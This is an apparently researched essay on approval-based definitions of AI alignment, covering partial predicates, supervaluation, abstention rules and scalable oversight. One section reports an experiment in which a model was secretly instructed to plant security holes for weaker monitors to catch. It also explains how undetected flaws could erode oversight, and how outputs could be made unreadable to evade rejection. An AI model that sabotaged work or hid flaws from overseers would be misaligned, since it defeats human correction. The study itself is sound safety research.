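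Suppose one evaluator, $E_1$, supplies the training labels, and a better-informed evaluator, $E_2$, supplies the hidden answers. If the trained system agrees with $E_2$ on questions that $E_1$ got wrong, it isn't merely predicting $E_1$. But the test can't show whether the system reports the truth or predicts $E_2$, because either would get a perfect score. An even better-informed $E_3$ could check $E_2$'s answers, but the same problem would arise for $E_3$. The human operator's labels in the vault example failed to rule out the thorough human simulator for the same reason. A system that predicts the best experts would still be extremely useful, but it wouldn't be reliable on outputs that those experts would get wrong.

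So neither a higher PGR nor a longer test on the same sort of questions would justify trusting a system about outputs that nobody can check. A reason to think that the uncheckable cases differ from the checkable ones only in size would help. A proof of 17 million lines consists of steps like those in short proofs, so a system that judges single steps reliably should also judge them reliably in the long proof. But it would need a very low error rate, because misjudging even one line in a million would produce about 17 mistakes over the whole proof.

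Researchers could also ask a system whether proofs are correct before anyone knows, and then check them in Lean. The system couldn't have read the answers during training, which would remove one of the worries about the weak-to-strong experiments. Good results would be strong evidence that the system can judge other unchecked proofs of the same kind, but much weaker evidence that it can judge proofs too obscure for anyone to translate into Lean, because whatever makes a proof hard to translate may also make it hard for the system to judge.

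Understanding how a system arrives at its answers would provide another kind of evidence. Burns and colleagues say that high test scores won't be enough when the stakes are high, and that researchers also need to know when and why their methods work. If researchers could show that the same internal calculation produces a system's answers about readable and unreadable proofs, they would have a reason to expect similar accuracy on both. None of the experiments described here shows this, and, as with the politicians' statements, a method can pick up political leaning when researchers want truth.

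Even a well-designed test might not help in the sailor's case. Researchers could collect witnesses' records of drowning sailors' last moments, hide them from a system, and measure how well the system guesses which sailors sang. But all those sailors had a witness nearby, so the results might not apply to a man who drowned alone.

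## Treating approval as a partly undefined predicate

A defender of an approval-based definition can accept that nobody will ever be able to judge some outputs, such as the claim that the sailor sang, and answer that the definition gives no verdict on them. The missing verdicts still matter because people combine verdicts, as when they ask whether at least one of two outputs is acceptable, or whether everything a system produces is. Logicians have worked out several ways to answer such questions when some of the outputs have no verdict.

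### A word whose rules run out

The philosopher Scott Soames invented the word "smidget" to show how a meaningful word can leave cases open. In Glanzberg's version (*Against Truth-Value Gaps*, 2004), anyone four feet tall or shorter is a smidget, anyone five feet tall or taller is not, and there are no other rules. Neither rule covers Mr Smallman, who is four feet six. "Smidget" is a partial predicate, meaning that its rules make it true of some things and false of others, and leave the rest undecided.

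This is different from not knowing something. Soames says in *The Possibility of Partial Definition* (2023) that even complete knowledge of the language and the world wouldn't justify applying such a word to an undecided case, or denying that it applies. Measuring Mr Smallman again therefore wouldn't settle whether the word applies to him. Speakers can still decide to extend the word to him later, which is why Jamie Tappenden, in *Comments on Soames' Understanding Truth* (2002), distinguishes leaving a case unsettled from settling it as indeterminate.

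A city that buys engineering designs from an AI system could define "approved" in the same way:

- If the city's engineers have checked a design and found it sound, it is approved.
- If they have checked it and found a fault, it is rejected, which means that it is not approved.

Neither rule covers a design too long for the engineers to read, so designs fall into three groups: approved, rejected and undecided. This departs from the strict reading of "if and only if E approves", under which anything that lacks approval is unacceptable.

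Soames (2002), in *Reply to Anil Gupta, Matthew McGrath, Jamie Tappenden and Timothy Williamson*, points out that no further facts could settle whether an undecided design is approved, although a new rule could. He therefore holds that people should refuse both "it is approved" and "it is not approved" outright, rather than just withhold judgement as they would while waiting for a test result.

### Two rival designs

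Suppose the system has produced four outputs. The engineers have approved output 1, a sea wall, and rejected output 2, a pump that would overheat. Outputs 3 and 4 are rival designs, both unreadable, for the software that will run the harbour's flood gates. The engineers know that exactly one of them can be right, but not which one. Is the statement "output 3 or output 4 is approved" true?

One treatment adds "undecided" (U) to true (T) and false (F), and works out the value of a compound sentence from the values of its parts. In the version called strong Kleene logic, after the logician Stephen Kleene, a compound gets a definite value only if it would have that value however the undecided parts turned out. "Not A" is undecided when A is. The other values are:

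| A | B | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | T | T | T |
| T | U | U | T |
| T | F | F | T |
| U | U | U | U |
| U | F | F | U |
| F | F | F | F |

"3 is approved" and "4 is approved" are both undecided, so "3 or 4 is approved" is undecided too. The table's result depends only on the two U's, so it can't reflect the fact that the designs are rivals. "3 or 4 is approved" gets the same value as "3 or 3 is approved".

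In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, Fine (1975) uses this defect to argue against all three-valued tables. His example is a blob on the border between pink and red. "It is pink or it is pink" is as undecided as "it is pink", but "it is pink or it is red" seems true, since the blob could be no other colour. Both sentences join two undecided parts with "or", so no table can give them different values.

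The alternative is supervaluation. *Singular Terms, Truth-Value Gaps, and Free Logic* (van Fraassen, 1966) introduced it for sentences about things that don't exist, such as "Pegasus has a white hind leg". Van Fraassen considered every way of assigning true or false to those sentences, applied ordinary two-valued logic to each assignment, and kept only the results that were the same under all of them. Fine adapted the method to vague words. An admissible completion decides all the undecided cases without changing anything already settled. A sentence is super-true if it is true on every admissible completion, super-false if it is false on every one, and otherwise undecided.

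Suppose the city adds a rule that when exactly one of two rival designs can be right, exactly one of them is approved. Approval then has two admissible completions over the four outputs. Completion X approves output 3 and rejects output 4, and completion Y does the reverse.

| Sentence | X | Y | Supervaluation | Strong Kleene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 is approved | T | T | True | True |
| 2 is approved | F | F | False | False |
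| 3 is approved | T | F | Undecided | Undecided |
| 4 is approved | F | T | Undecided | Undecided |
| 3 or 4 is approved | T | T | True | Undecided |
| 3 and 4 are both approved | F | F | False | Undecided |
| 3 is approved or it isn't | T | T | True | Undecided |

Strong Kleene logic even leaves "if 3 is approved, then 3 is approved" undecided. Soames, who uses the Kleene tables, thinks that losing some classical rules for undefined sentences is not a serious problem. He also mentions that one could add a special "if", with which a conditional is true whenever every way of closing the gaps makes it true. This would apply supervaluation to that one word.

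### The verdict on a whole system

People usually call a system aligned, not a single output. The simplest way to extend the definition is

$$S \text{ is aligned} \iff \text{every output of } S \text{ is approved.}$$

"Every output is approved" works like a long chain of "and"s. One rejected output makes it false, whatever the others are like. If there are no rejected outputs but one is undecided, strong Kleene logic leaves the whole sentence undecided. Supervaluation usually agrees, but not always:

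| Outputs of the system | Strong Kleene | Supervaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only | Aligned | Aligned |
| 1 and 2 | Misaligned | Misaligned |
| 1, 2 and 3 | Misaligned | Misaligned |
| 1 and 3 | Undecided | Undecided |
| 1, 3 and 4 | Undecided | Misaligned |

In the last row, the system is misaligned even though the engineers have rejected nothing, because one of the rival designs counts as rejected under each completion. Fine gives a similar example, "All pretenders to the throne are the rightful monarch", which is false even if each pretender's claim is a borderline case. The result makes sense if the system recommended both designs, but it is too harsh if the city asked for two options to compare. In that case, it would be better to count the pair as a single output.

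The row with outputs 1 and 3 matters more in practice. A system might produce a million approved outputs and one unreadable proof, and it would then count as neither aligned nor misaligned under the definition. Supervaluation makes "it is aligned or it is misaligned" true, but that doesn't help a regulator decide whether to license the system.

A threshold would help a little. Suppose a system counts as aligned if at least 99% of its outputs are approved, and it produces a thousand outputs. If 992 are approved, 5 rejected and 3 undecided, the approved share is between 99.2% and 99.5% however the undecided outputs are classified, so the system is aligned. If 985 are approved, 5 rejected and 10 undecided, the share could be between 98.5% and 99.5%, so whether the system is aligned is again undecided. A threshold also treats all outputs as equally important, although one bad design for the flood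 gates could do more harm than hundreds of bad letters to residents.

### Ignoring the undecided outputs, or counting completions

The city could instead restrict the definition to the decided zone and call a system aligned if the engineers approved every output on which they reached a decision. The system that produced outputs 1 and 3 would then be aligned. But so would a system that produced only unreadable designs, since none of its outputs would count. Worse, a developer whose system produces 90 approved designs and 10 rejected ones could get it to qualify as aligned by making the 10 rejected designs too complicated to read.

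Another possibility is to give undecided outputs a degree of approval. The *primer on vagueness*, a posting on a logic mailing list, describes how some logicians give a borderline sentence such as "Harry is bald" a value between fully true and fully false. In the usual version, an "or" sentence gets the higher of its parts' values. If outputs 3 and 4 each have a value of 0.5, then "3 or 4 is approved" also gets 0.5, which again loses the information that they are rivals.

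Counting completions avoids this. Let the degree of a sentence be the share of admissible completions on which it is true:

$$\deg(p) = \frac{\text{number of admissible completions on which } p \text{ is true}}{\text{number of admissible completions}}$$

Then "3 is approved" has degree 1/2, "3 or 4 is approved" has degree 1, and "3 and 4 are both approved" has degree 0.

The shares depend on matters unrelated to the design. Suppose the system also writes a maintenance manual for design 3. Nobody can judge the manual, and the city's rules allow it to be approved only if design 3 is. This gives three completions: 3 and its manual are both approved, 3 is approved without the manual, or 4 is approved and the manual isn't. Adding the manual has raised the degree of "3 is approved" from 1/2 to 2/3. The city could prevent this by giving the completions unequal weights, but it would need a reason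 for the weights.

Degrees are also a poor guide to whole systems. If a system has ten undecided outputs that don't constrain each other, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ completions, and all ten outputs are approved in only one of them. The system's degree of alignment would be about 0.1%, even if every output were excellent.

### Who decides which completions are admissible

"3 or 4 is approved" came out true because the city had a rule that exactly one of the rivals is approved. Without that rule there are two more completions, one on which both are rejected and one on which both are approved. The sentence is then undecided, as in strong Kleene logic, because it is false if both are rejected and true on the other completions. Van Fraassen's original method would give the same result if it treated the two verdicts like two sentences about Pegasus, because it doesn't restrict how the values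 of such sentences combine.

The results therefore depend largely on which completions are allowed, and supervaluation offers little help in choosing them. Fine informally describes an admissible completion as one that fits some way of making the language more precise, but officially he treats admissibility as "primitive", meaning he doesn't define it. This does little harm with colours, because competent speakers agree that nothing is both red and pink all over.

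The engineers know that exactly one design can be *right*, but it follows that exactly one is *approved* only if approval has to match what is right. A real evaluator might well reject both. So the city's rule brings ground truth back into a definition that was meant to do without it. A defender may accept this, because the rule uses only a fact that the engineers can establish, but she has to say so in the definition. If developers can choose the completions, they can make their own system count as aligned by ruling out every completion on which one of its outputs is rejected.

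### One of them, but neither in particular

Under the city's rule, "3 or 4 is approved" is true, but neither "3 is approved" nor "4 is approved" is true. Many people find this hard to accept, since an "or" sentence is supposed to be true only if one of its parts is. *Vagueness and many-valued logic* (Dorr, 2005) lists that principle among the claims that define the three-valued approach.

Fine replies that the objection uses "true" in two senses. On any single completion, an "or" sentence is true only if one of its parts is. But the sentence can be super-true, meaning true on every completion, without any of its parts being super-true. He compares this with ambiguity. Suppose John has gone fishing and someone says, "John went to the bank or he didn't." That is true whether "bank" means a riverside or a place that keeps money. But "John went to the bank" is true on the first meaning and false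 on the second, so neither it nor its denial is true on both.

This answers the charge of contradiction, but it doesn't tell the council which design to install. If 3 or 4 is approved, the council can set money aside for one gate system rather than two. It can't find out which one by studying the definition more carefully, because the definition doesn't settle the question.

### Where the undecided zone ends

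The boundary of the undecided zone may be unclear too. A referee can plainly read a three-page proof but not seventeen million lines. It is unclear whether "checkable" applies to a proof of 3,000 pages, which one determined person might finish in a few years, so it is also unclear whether "undecided" does. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* explains that it threatens any theory with a middle zone, because people who introduce the zone to avoid a sharp line between true and false end up with a sharp line between true and undecided.

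Soames (2003), in *Higher-Order Vagueness for Partially Defined Predicates*, accepts that "determinately bald" seems to be as partial as "bald". He answers that we shouldn't assume the three zones cover every case, because for some people there may be no grounds even for saying that the rules leave their case undecided. For the city, this would mean that some systems aren't even clearly "undecided".

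But Soames also thinks that an invented word can avoid the problem if it is determinate what its rules are and the rules contain no vague or partial terms. The city could call a design undecided if three named engineers have not all signed a verdict within 30 days, rather than "within a reasonable time", which is vague. The 30-day cutoff is arbitrary, and a design whose third signature arrives on day 31 would still count as undecided, but everyone can see where the cutoff is.

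Moving the line later is riskier. On Soames's account in *Precis of Understanding Truth* (2002), speakers may apply a vague word to an undecided case, and the word then also covers anything similar enough to that case. Robertson's *On Soames's Solution to the Sorites Paradox* (2000) shows how this can go wrong with a row of six items, which could be six designs, each slightly more complicated than the last. A and B are approved, C and D are undecided, and E and F are rejected. Each design is similar enough to the next for the rule to apply. An engineer who confirms that B is approved commits herself to approving C. Confirming C then commits her to approving D, and confirming D commits her to approving E, which the rules have already rejected.

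One remedy is to let similarity extend approval to undecided designs but not to rejected ones. Robertson finds that restriction ad hoc as an account of how ordinary words work. A city writing its own definition can adopt it anyway, but the city would still approve D just because D resembles a design that resembles an approved one.

### A hidden line, or no gap at all

Timothy Williamson holds the epistemic view, which says that vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can know. On this view, some exact number of hairs separates people who are bald from people who aren't. In a passage that Soames quotes, Williamson argues that Soames already has to accept a hidden boundary between true and undefined. He suggests it would be simpler to accept "a hidden sharp boundary between truth and falsity" and have no undefined cases.

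If Williamson is right about "approved", design 3 is already either approved or not approved, and every system is already either aligned or misaligned under the definition, even when nobody can discover which.

Soames replies that the rules of a language explain why a word applies to the clear cases and not to the clear non-cases, but that any further line between the two would be mysterious and arbitrary. His strongest example is another invented word, "bluege". Imagined islanders stipulate that the blue things on their island are bluege and that things of other colours, including green, are not. Later they consider a shade four barely noticeable steps from both the nearest bluege shade and the nearest green one. Nothing they have said or done favours either answer about whether it is bluege. Likewise, nothing in the city's two rules favours either answer about design 3. A hidden line is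 easier to believe in for an old word such as "good", because its use by millions of people might fix a boundary in ways nobody can trace.

Glanzberg objects to gaps of every kind. He holds that an assertion either succeeds in saying something correct or doesn't, with no third outcome. If a developer announces that its system is aligned while one output is undecided, the announcement isn't correct, so he sees no reason not to call it false. Soames answers that an assertion can be incorrect for other reasons. Before a lottery draw, the statement "my ticket will lose" may be true, but the ticket holder shouldn't assert it because she doesn't know it. Likewise, nobody could know that the system is aligned, since even all the facts wouldn't justify the claim. Both philosophers agree that the developer shouldn't make the announcement, but they disagree about whether a critic may say that the system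 is *not* aligned. Soames thinks she may not, because she couldn't know that either.

### Which gaps supervaluation fits

Supervaluation treats every admissible completion as equally legitimate, which is reasonable when the gap comes from an incomplete rule. Fine says people can close such gaps, unlike others, by deciding to extend a word's meaning without changing it. Suppose the city knew exactly how a thirty-year coastal plan would turn out, including which streets would flood and what everyone would pay. Residents could still disagree about whether to call it good, because their use of "good" doesn't settle how to weigh lost homes against higher taxes. Each acceptable way of weighing them is a completion. If a plan is good on all of them, the city can approve it without choosing one.

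The unread proof is different because it is already either valid or invalid. If line nine million contains a mistake, mathematicians can't make the proof valid by redefining the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the distinction with a boy whom people can't classify as obese by looking at him. His mother may be able to settle the question by calculating his body mass index, so they lacked only the means to answer it. Fine makes the same point about numbers. If "nice" means "greater than 15", then "there are infinitely many nice twin primes" may be impossible to prove or disprove, but it isn't vague.

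Using supervaluation for missing evidence would treat a wrong answer as one of several legitimate ones and discard information. If tests on a sample of the code suggest a 90% chance that the proof is valid, an evaluator should use that figure, but under supervaluation she could say only that the proof is valid on some completions and invalid on others. The sailor's song is also a case of missing evidence for a realist, who thinks he either sang or didn't. An anti-realist can't use supervaluation for the song either, because it makes "he sang or he didn't" true, and she won't assert that without evidence.

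Supervaluation partly fits cases where it is unsettled what an evaluator would say in conditions that never arise. Stalnaker supports conditional excluded middle by holding that "closest" is vague, which amounts to treating each choice of a closest situation as a completion. If a referee approves the long proof in every situation that might count as closest, it is super-true that she would approve it. But this works only if the definition says enough about her long life to determine which situations to consider. Otherwise, people who fill in the details differently will use different sets of completions.

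The rival flood-gate designs involve two of these gaps at once. The city lacks evidence about whether design 3 works, and its rules leave open whether the design counts as approved. Suppose the city installs design 3 and the next storm floods the harbour. If "approved" was always supposed to mean "works", completion X was wrong from the start, and the city should have been estimating how likely each design was to work. If "approved" meant only what the rules made it mean, the flood doesn't show that X was inadmissible before the storm, but the rules now reject design 3 because the flood has given the engineers a fault to find.

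## What a system should do when approval is undecided

The harbour needs flood gates even though the city's rules don't settle whether either design is approved. If an approval-based definition gives no verdict on a design, it also doesn't determine whether an AI system should release it, so the system's developers have to add a rule for such cases.

A system could treat undecided outputs as forbidden, but it would then withhold every design that evaluators can't read, including the sound ones. Treating undecided outputs as permitted would reward developers for making faulty designs unreadable. The system could also abstain and ask for help, which works only if someone, such as an outside specialist, can find the answer. Or it could release an output when the odds that it is sound are high enough.

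### The abstention threshold

Let $p$ be the probability that an output is good. Releasing a good output brings a gain $b$, releasing a bad one brings a loss $L$, and abstaining brings 0. Releasing is better than abstaining on average if

$$p\,b - (1-p)\,L > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{L}{b+L}.$$

With $b = 1$ and $L = 9$, the threshold is 0.9, because it takes nine good outputs to make up for one bad one.

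This is a version of Chow's rule, published in 1970 for programs that sort things into classes and may decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states it in different units, with a penalty of 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one and $c$ for abstaining. The program should answer only if its best answer has a probability above $1-c$. In the example above, $c = b/(b+L) = 0.1$. The program only needs to determine whether the probability is above the threshold, not its exact value. If $c = 0.2$, the threshold is 0.8, so the program should answer whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

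### When the probability is a range

Even that may be too much to ask. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are known exactly, which it considers impossible in practice. Suppose engineers can say only that an unreadable drainage design has a probability between 0.85 and 0.95 of working. With $b = 1$ and $L = 9$, the expected value of releasing it is $10p - 9$, which runs from −0.5 to +0.5. Three rules give different advice:

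- **Maximin** picks the option with the best worst case. Releasing could have an expected value as low as −0.5, while abstaining has 0, so the system abstains.
- **Unanimity** recommends an option only if it is best at every probability in the range. Releasing is best above 0.9 and abstaining is best below it, so unanimity recommends neither. The city has to name a default, and if the default is to abstain, the result is the same as under maximin.
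- **The permissive rule** allows any option that is best at some probability in the range, so the system may do either.

Maximin can be very cautious. If a design's probability of working were between 0.899 and 0.99, the system would abstain because its worst-case expected value would be −0.01, even though the expected value could be as high as +0.9. The permissive rule can be reckless, since it would let the system release a design whose probability of working was anywhere between 0.5 and 0.901.

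For the claim that the sailor sang, the range might extend from nearly 0 to nearly 1. The system would do better to answer that no evidence survives than to release the claim or stay silent, because evaluators can check that answer by searching the records.

### The cost of refusing

So far abstaining has cost nothing, which is often unrealistic. If a patient is getting worse and a system withholds a treatment that would probably help, she suffers for its caution. Let $k$ be the loss from abstaining, measured from her present condition, as $b$ and $L$ are. Releasing is now better if

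$$p\,b - (1-p)\,L > -k \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{L-k}{b+L}.$$

For a treatment with a probability of success between 0.85 and 0.95, and with $b = 1$ and $L = 9$ as before, the advice changes as $k$ grows:

| Loss from abstaining | Threshold | Maximin | Unanimity | Permissive rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | Abstain | No recommendation | Either |
| 0.3 | 0.87 | Abstain | No recommendation | Either |
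| 1 | 0.80 | Release | Release | Release |

When $k = 1$, even the most cautious rule favours treatment, because the worst expected value of treating is −0.5 and the expected value of withholding treatment is −1. If withholding treatment were as harmful as a bad treatment ($k = 9$), the threshold would fall to zero.

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) sets out a form of Chow's rule in which the penalty for abstaining varies from case to case. A system that handles different kinds of output needs a rule like this, because mathematicians can usually wait for a proof, but a coastal city that puts off choosing a plan is still exposed to storms. Developers may set $k$ too low, since people complain about bad outputs but rarely find out about good ones that a system withheld.

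### When there is no fact to be uncertain about

A range of probabilities makes sense when evidence is missing. It makes less sense when the rules themselves leave a case open, because there may be no fact for the probabilities to be about. Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, asks how to act in such cases. A man called Alpha enters a machine, the Cabinet, and a person called Omega comes out, so altered that it is indeterminate whether he is Alpha. Beforehand, a broker offers Alpha a deal. If he gives up $100, which he would otherwise spend on a last party, Omega will receive thousands. Alpha cares only about himself, and Williams scores the outcomes like this:

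| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Reject | +10 | −90 |

If Alpha had a 50% chance of surviving, the expected value would be 0 for investing and −40 for rejecting, so he should invest. But when his survival is indeterminate, he has no probabilities to weight the columns by, so he can't calculate an expected value for either option.

Williams explores the permissive rule, which the philosopher Brian Weatherson named Caprice. Each way of settling whether Alpha is Omega corresponds to a completion, and Alpha may choose any option that is best on at least one completion, so he may either invest or reject. Williams adds a second rule, Randomize, under which Alpha chooses at random, giving each option a probability that matches the share of completions favouring it. Williams aims to work out a theory on which acting this way would be rational, and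 doesn't claim to have proved that people should do so.

Caprice has worrying implications for the flood gates. Suppose installing design 3 is worth +1 on the completion that approves it and −9 on the other, while installing design 4 is worth −9 on the first and +1 on the second. The city could also keep working its old gates by hand, which is worth 0 on both. Each design is best on one completion, so Caprice permits either design and forbids keeping the old gates. Someone who followed maximin would keep the old gates, and so would someone who thought the designs equally likely to work, since installing either would have an expected value of −4. It therefore matters a great deal whether the city lacks evidence about the designs or lacks a rule for classifying them.

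In *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values* (2016), Williams argues that choices between conflicting values are also choices under indeterminacy. That would include the choice of a resident who can't decide how to weigh lost homes against higher taxes. Williams's *Indeterminate Oughts* compares three kinds of answer to the question of how people should act when it is indeterminate what they morally ought to do, and concludes that it is too early to tell which is right.

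### Permissible choices that add up to a loss

Suppose Alpha invests, and the broker then offers to cancel the deal and refund half the money, enough for a mediocre party. Caprice permits Alpha to accept, because if he is not Omega, accepting gives him −95 rather than −100. But accepting leaves him with +5 if he is Omega and −95 if he is not, while rejecting the original deal would have given him +10 or −90, so he is worse off either way. If he makes both choices at random with even chances, this happens a quarter of the time.

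A city could make the same mistake by buying parts that fit only design 3 and then selling them at half price because design 4 might be approved instead. Each step is best on some completion, but taking both wastes money on every completion.

Williams's remedy is for the agent to keep track of which completions remain. Each action eliminates the completions on which it was wrong, and later actions must be best on at least one that remains. After investing, Alpha must act as though he is Omega, so he turns down the refund. An AI system that runs as many separate copies would need a shared record to do this, or one copy might buy the parts and another sell them.

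Moss rejects the idea behind this remedy in *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*. She argues that no basic norm of rationality governs how a person's choices at different times must fit together, and proposes other theories of action under indeterminacy. If she is right, buying the parts on one completion doesn't by itself oblige the city to stay with that completion.

Adam Elga found that Caprice can forbid waiting even when Alpha would be paid to wait and would have the same options later. Suppose the broker offers Alpha a few dollars, worth +1, to wait five minutes before deciding, and Alpha knows that he will then choose at random. If he is Omega, waiting is worth $0.5 \times 100 + 0.5 \times 10 + 1 = 56$, less than the 100 from investing now. If he is not, waiting is worth −94, less than the −90 from rejecting now. Caprice forbids waiting because it isn't best on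 either completion.

Williams agrees that Alpha should wait and looks for ways to change the theory. If Alpha can choose a whole plan at the start, "wait, then invest" is worth 101 or −99, and "wait, then reject" is worth 11 or −89. Each plan is best on one completion, so Alpha is allowed to wait. But people can't plan for every later offer, and Williams accepts that a theory of choice should also help people who haven't planned. Similarly, if a system abstains and asks for more time without a plan for what to do when the time runs out, the delay may count as a mistake under a rule like Caprice.

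### Thresholds from questions with known answers

When the problem is missing evidence, a developer can try to estimate how reliable a system is. Conformal methods set a threshold using a calibration set, which contains cases for which someone already knows the right answers. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses such a threshold to decide when a language model should reply "I don't know".

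Suppose a model answers 99 calibration questions and each answer gets an uncertainty score, based for example on how probable the model found its own words. The developer wants the model to answer 80% of new questions, so she sets the cut-off at the 80th lowest score. If a new question comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has an 80% chance of falling at or below the cut-off. The only assumption here is exchangeability, which means that the calibration questions and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order.

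Xu and colleagues also derive a bound on how often the model is right when it answers. If 60% of the calibration answers are right, at least 95% of right answers pass the cut-off, and the model answers at most 81% of questions, then

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{answers}) \;\ge\; \frac{0.95 \times 0.60}{0.81} \approx 70\%.$$

The calculation treats the share of right answers in the calibration set as the true rate, which a small set may miss.

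Across six datasets, their method averaged 75.0% correct on the questions the model answered, more than any other method they tested. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, answering does more good than harm only above 90% accuracy, so at 75.0% the model would do better to stay silent.

They set the cut-off after training because earlier work found that rewarding refusal too strongly in training can make a model refuse indiscriminately. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) addresses the drawbacks of refusal by using calibration to change how the model samples its answers, so that reliable and useful ones become more likely, instead of filtering finished answers.

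### When the new cases are harder

Known answers can be scarce, especially if each one takes an expert's time. Suppose a developer wants to be 90% sure that no more than 10% of accepted answers are wrong. She needs at least 22 accepted calibration answers, all of them right, because if the error rate were above 10%, the chance of 22 right answers in a row would be below $0.9^{22}$, which is just under 10%. If she tries 20 possible cut-offs and corrects for the greater chance that one passes by luck, she needs 51.

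*Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) shows that a guarantee of this kind can be valid and still mislead. The guarantee limits how often the procedure certifies a bad cut-off, and certifying nothing counts as a success. A procedure that issues certificates for only 5% of calibration sets, all of them wrong, therefore satisfies a guarantee that allows a 10% failure rate. In one of Balaji's simulations, a standard method issued certificates in 0.4% of trials, and 69% of those were wrong, though most of the wrong ones missed the target only slightly.

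The guarantee also no longer holds if new questions differ from the calibration questions. Balaji calibrated small language models on school mathematics, then applied the same cut-offs to science, common-sense and logic questions. The error rate among accepted answers exceeded the target in 40 of the 45 comparisons where the new task was harder, and in none of the 27 where it was easier. The error rate among accepted answers was typically 94% of the rate among all answers to the new task, so the filter barely reduced it.

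Undecided outputs will often be harder cases, because difficulty is a common reason nobody can judge them. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) also tunes its cut-offs on cases with known answers, but claims no conformal guarantee. One reason it gives is a change in the kind of question.

Optimising against the filter can make it less reliable even when the task stays the same. When Balaji generated 32 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score, the error rate among accepted answers rose to as much as 1.52 times the target, because some of the selected answers scored high but were wrong.

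### Adjusting caution after each mistake

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, avoid the assumption that new cases resemble old ones. Their system always has a safe fallback, such as doing nothing. Several weaker AI overseers score each possible action, and $\Delta(a)$ is the total difference between their scores for action $a$ and for the fallback. If $U(a)$ is how useful the main system rates the action, it picks the action with the highest value of

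$$U(a) - \lambda\,\Delta(a).$$

A larger $\lambda$ makes the system more cautious. After each action, someone observes the loss $\ell$, which is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise in the simplest case, and the system updates

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta(\ell - \alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is the violation rate that people are willing to accept and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.3$, a violation raises $\lambda$ by 0.285 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 harmless actions to cancel one violation. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run violation rate ends up at or below $\alpha$, even if an adversary chooses the situations.

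They tested this on 300 real software faults. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three repairs for each, and half the time the researchers secretly told it to put a security hole in the most thorough one. The overseers were ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and each reviewed the repairs with access to only four other files from the project. With a target of 5%, the system chose a repair with a planted hole in 5.0% of cases, and with a target of 10% it did so in 9.7%. The 5% target fixed 14.3% of the faults, about half the 29.0% fixed when the system ignored the overseers, but ignoring them let in planted holes 55.0% of the time. Always choosing the least thorough repair fixed 12.0%. The trade-off was much milder in a text-based adventure game, where a 15% target cut ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward.

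The proof requires a harmless fallback, which a doctor doesn't have if her patient will get worse without treatment. It also limits only the long-run rate of violations, so Overman and Bayati consider the method less suitable for very rare catastrophes. For example, a city can't let several sea walls fail in order to learn how cautious it should be.

Above all, someone has to observe the losses. The method still works if the feedback has random errors that average out, or arrives late within a fixed limit, but not if nobody ever discovers the harm. If the system releases an unreadable design with a hidden flaw, the recorded loss is 0 and $\lambda$ falls, just as it would after a sound design. After enough undetected flaws, $\lambda$ would reach 0, and the system would choose its next design without using the overseers' scores.

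## Judging forecasts and advice after the outcome is known

Some flaws never come to light, but many outputs that nobody can judge on release are easy to judge later. If an AI system forecasts in January that a storm has a 70% chance of flooding the harbour before May, nobody can tell then whether the harbour will flood, but anyone can check in May. Forecasters call the point when the outcome becomes known "resolution". Hindsight approval is approval that an evaluator gives after an output's consequences are known or have been simulated.

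If a forecast gives a harbour a 70% chance of flooding, seeing whether it floods doesn't show whether 70% was a good estimate. Evaluators therefore score forecasts with a formula and average the scores over many questions.

### Scores that make honesty pay

A bad formula can teach forecasters to misreport what they think. Glenn Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, complained that forecasters often found it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to analyse the weather. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score that gives them no reason to do this. Let $p$ be the probability a forecaster reports, and let $y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier loss is $(p-y)^2$, and lower is better. (Brier also counted the error in the probability of "no", which doubles every figure.)

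If she really believes that the probability is $q$, her expected loss is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2.$$

She can't change the first term, and the second is zero only if she reports $p = q$. If she believes the probability is 0.7, her expected penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25 for reporting 0.9.

A proper scoring rule is one under which honest reporting gives the best expected score. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse. The logarithmic rule is also strictly proper. Its loss is $-\ln p$ if the event happens and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it doesn't. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, contrast such rules with the linear score, which has intuitive appeal but isn't proper. On a yes-or-no question, the linear loss is 1 minus the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Here are the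 expected losses of someone whose belief is 0.7:

| Reported probability | Brier loss | Logarithmic loss | Linear loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | Infinite | 0.30 |

Under the linear rule she does best by claiming certainty.

Gneiting and Raftery also give a recipe that covers essentially all proper rules. For a yes-or-no question, take a strictly convex function $G$, whose graph curves upwards like a bowl. Pay the forecaster $G(p) + (1-p)G'(p)$ if the event happens and $G(p) - pG'(p)$ if it doesn't. Her expected payment is then

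$$G(p) + (q-p)\,G'(p),$$

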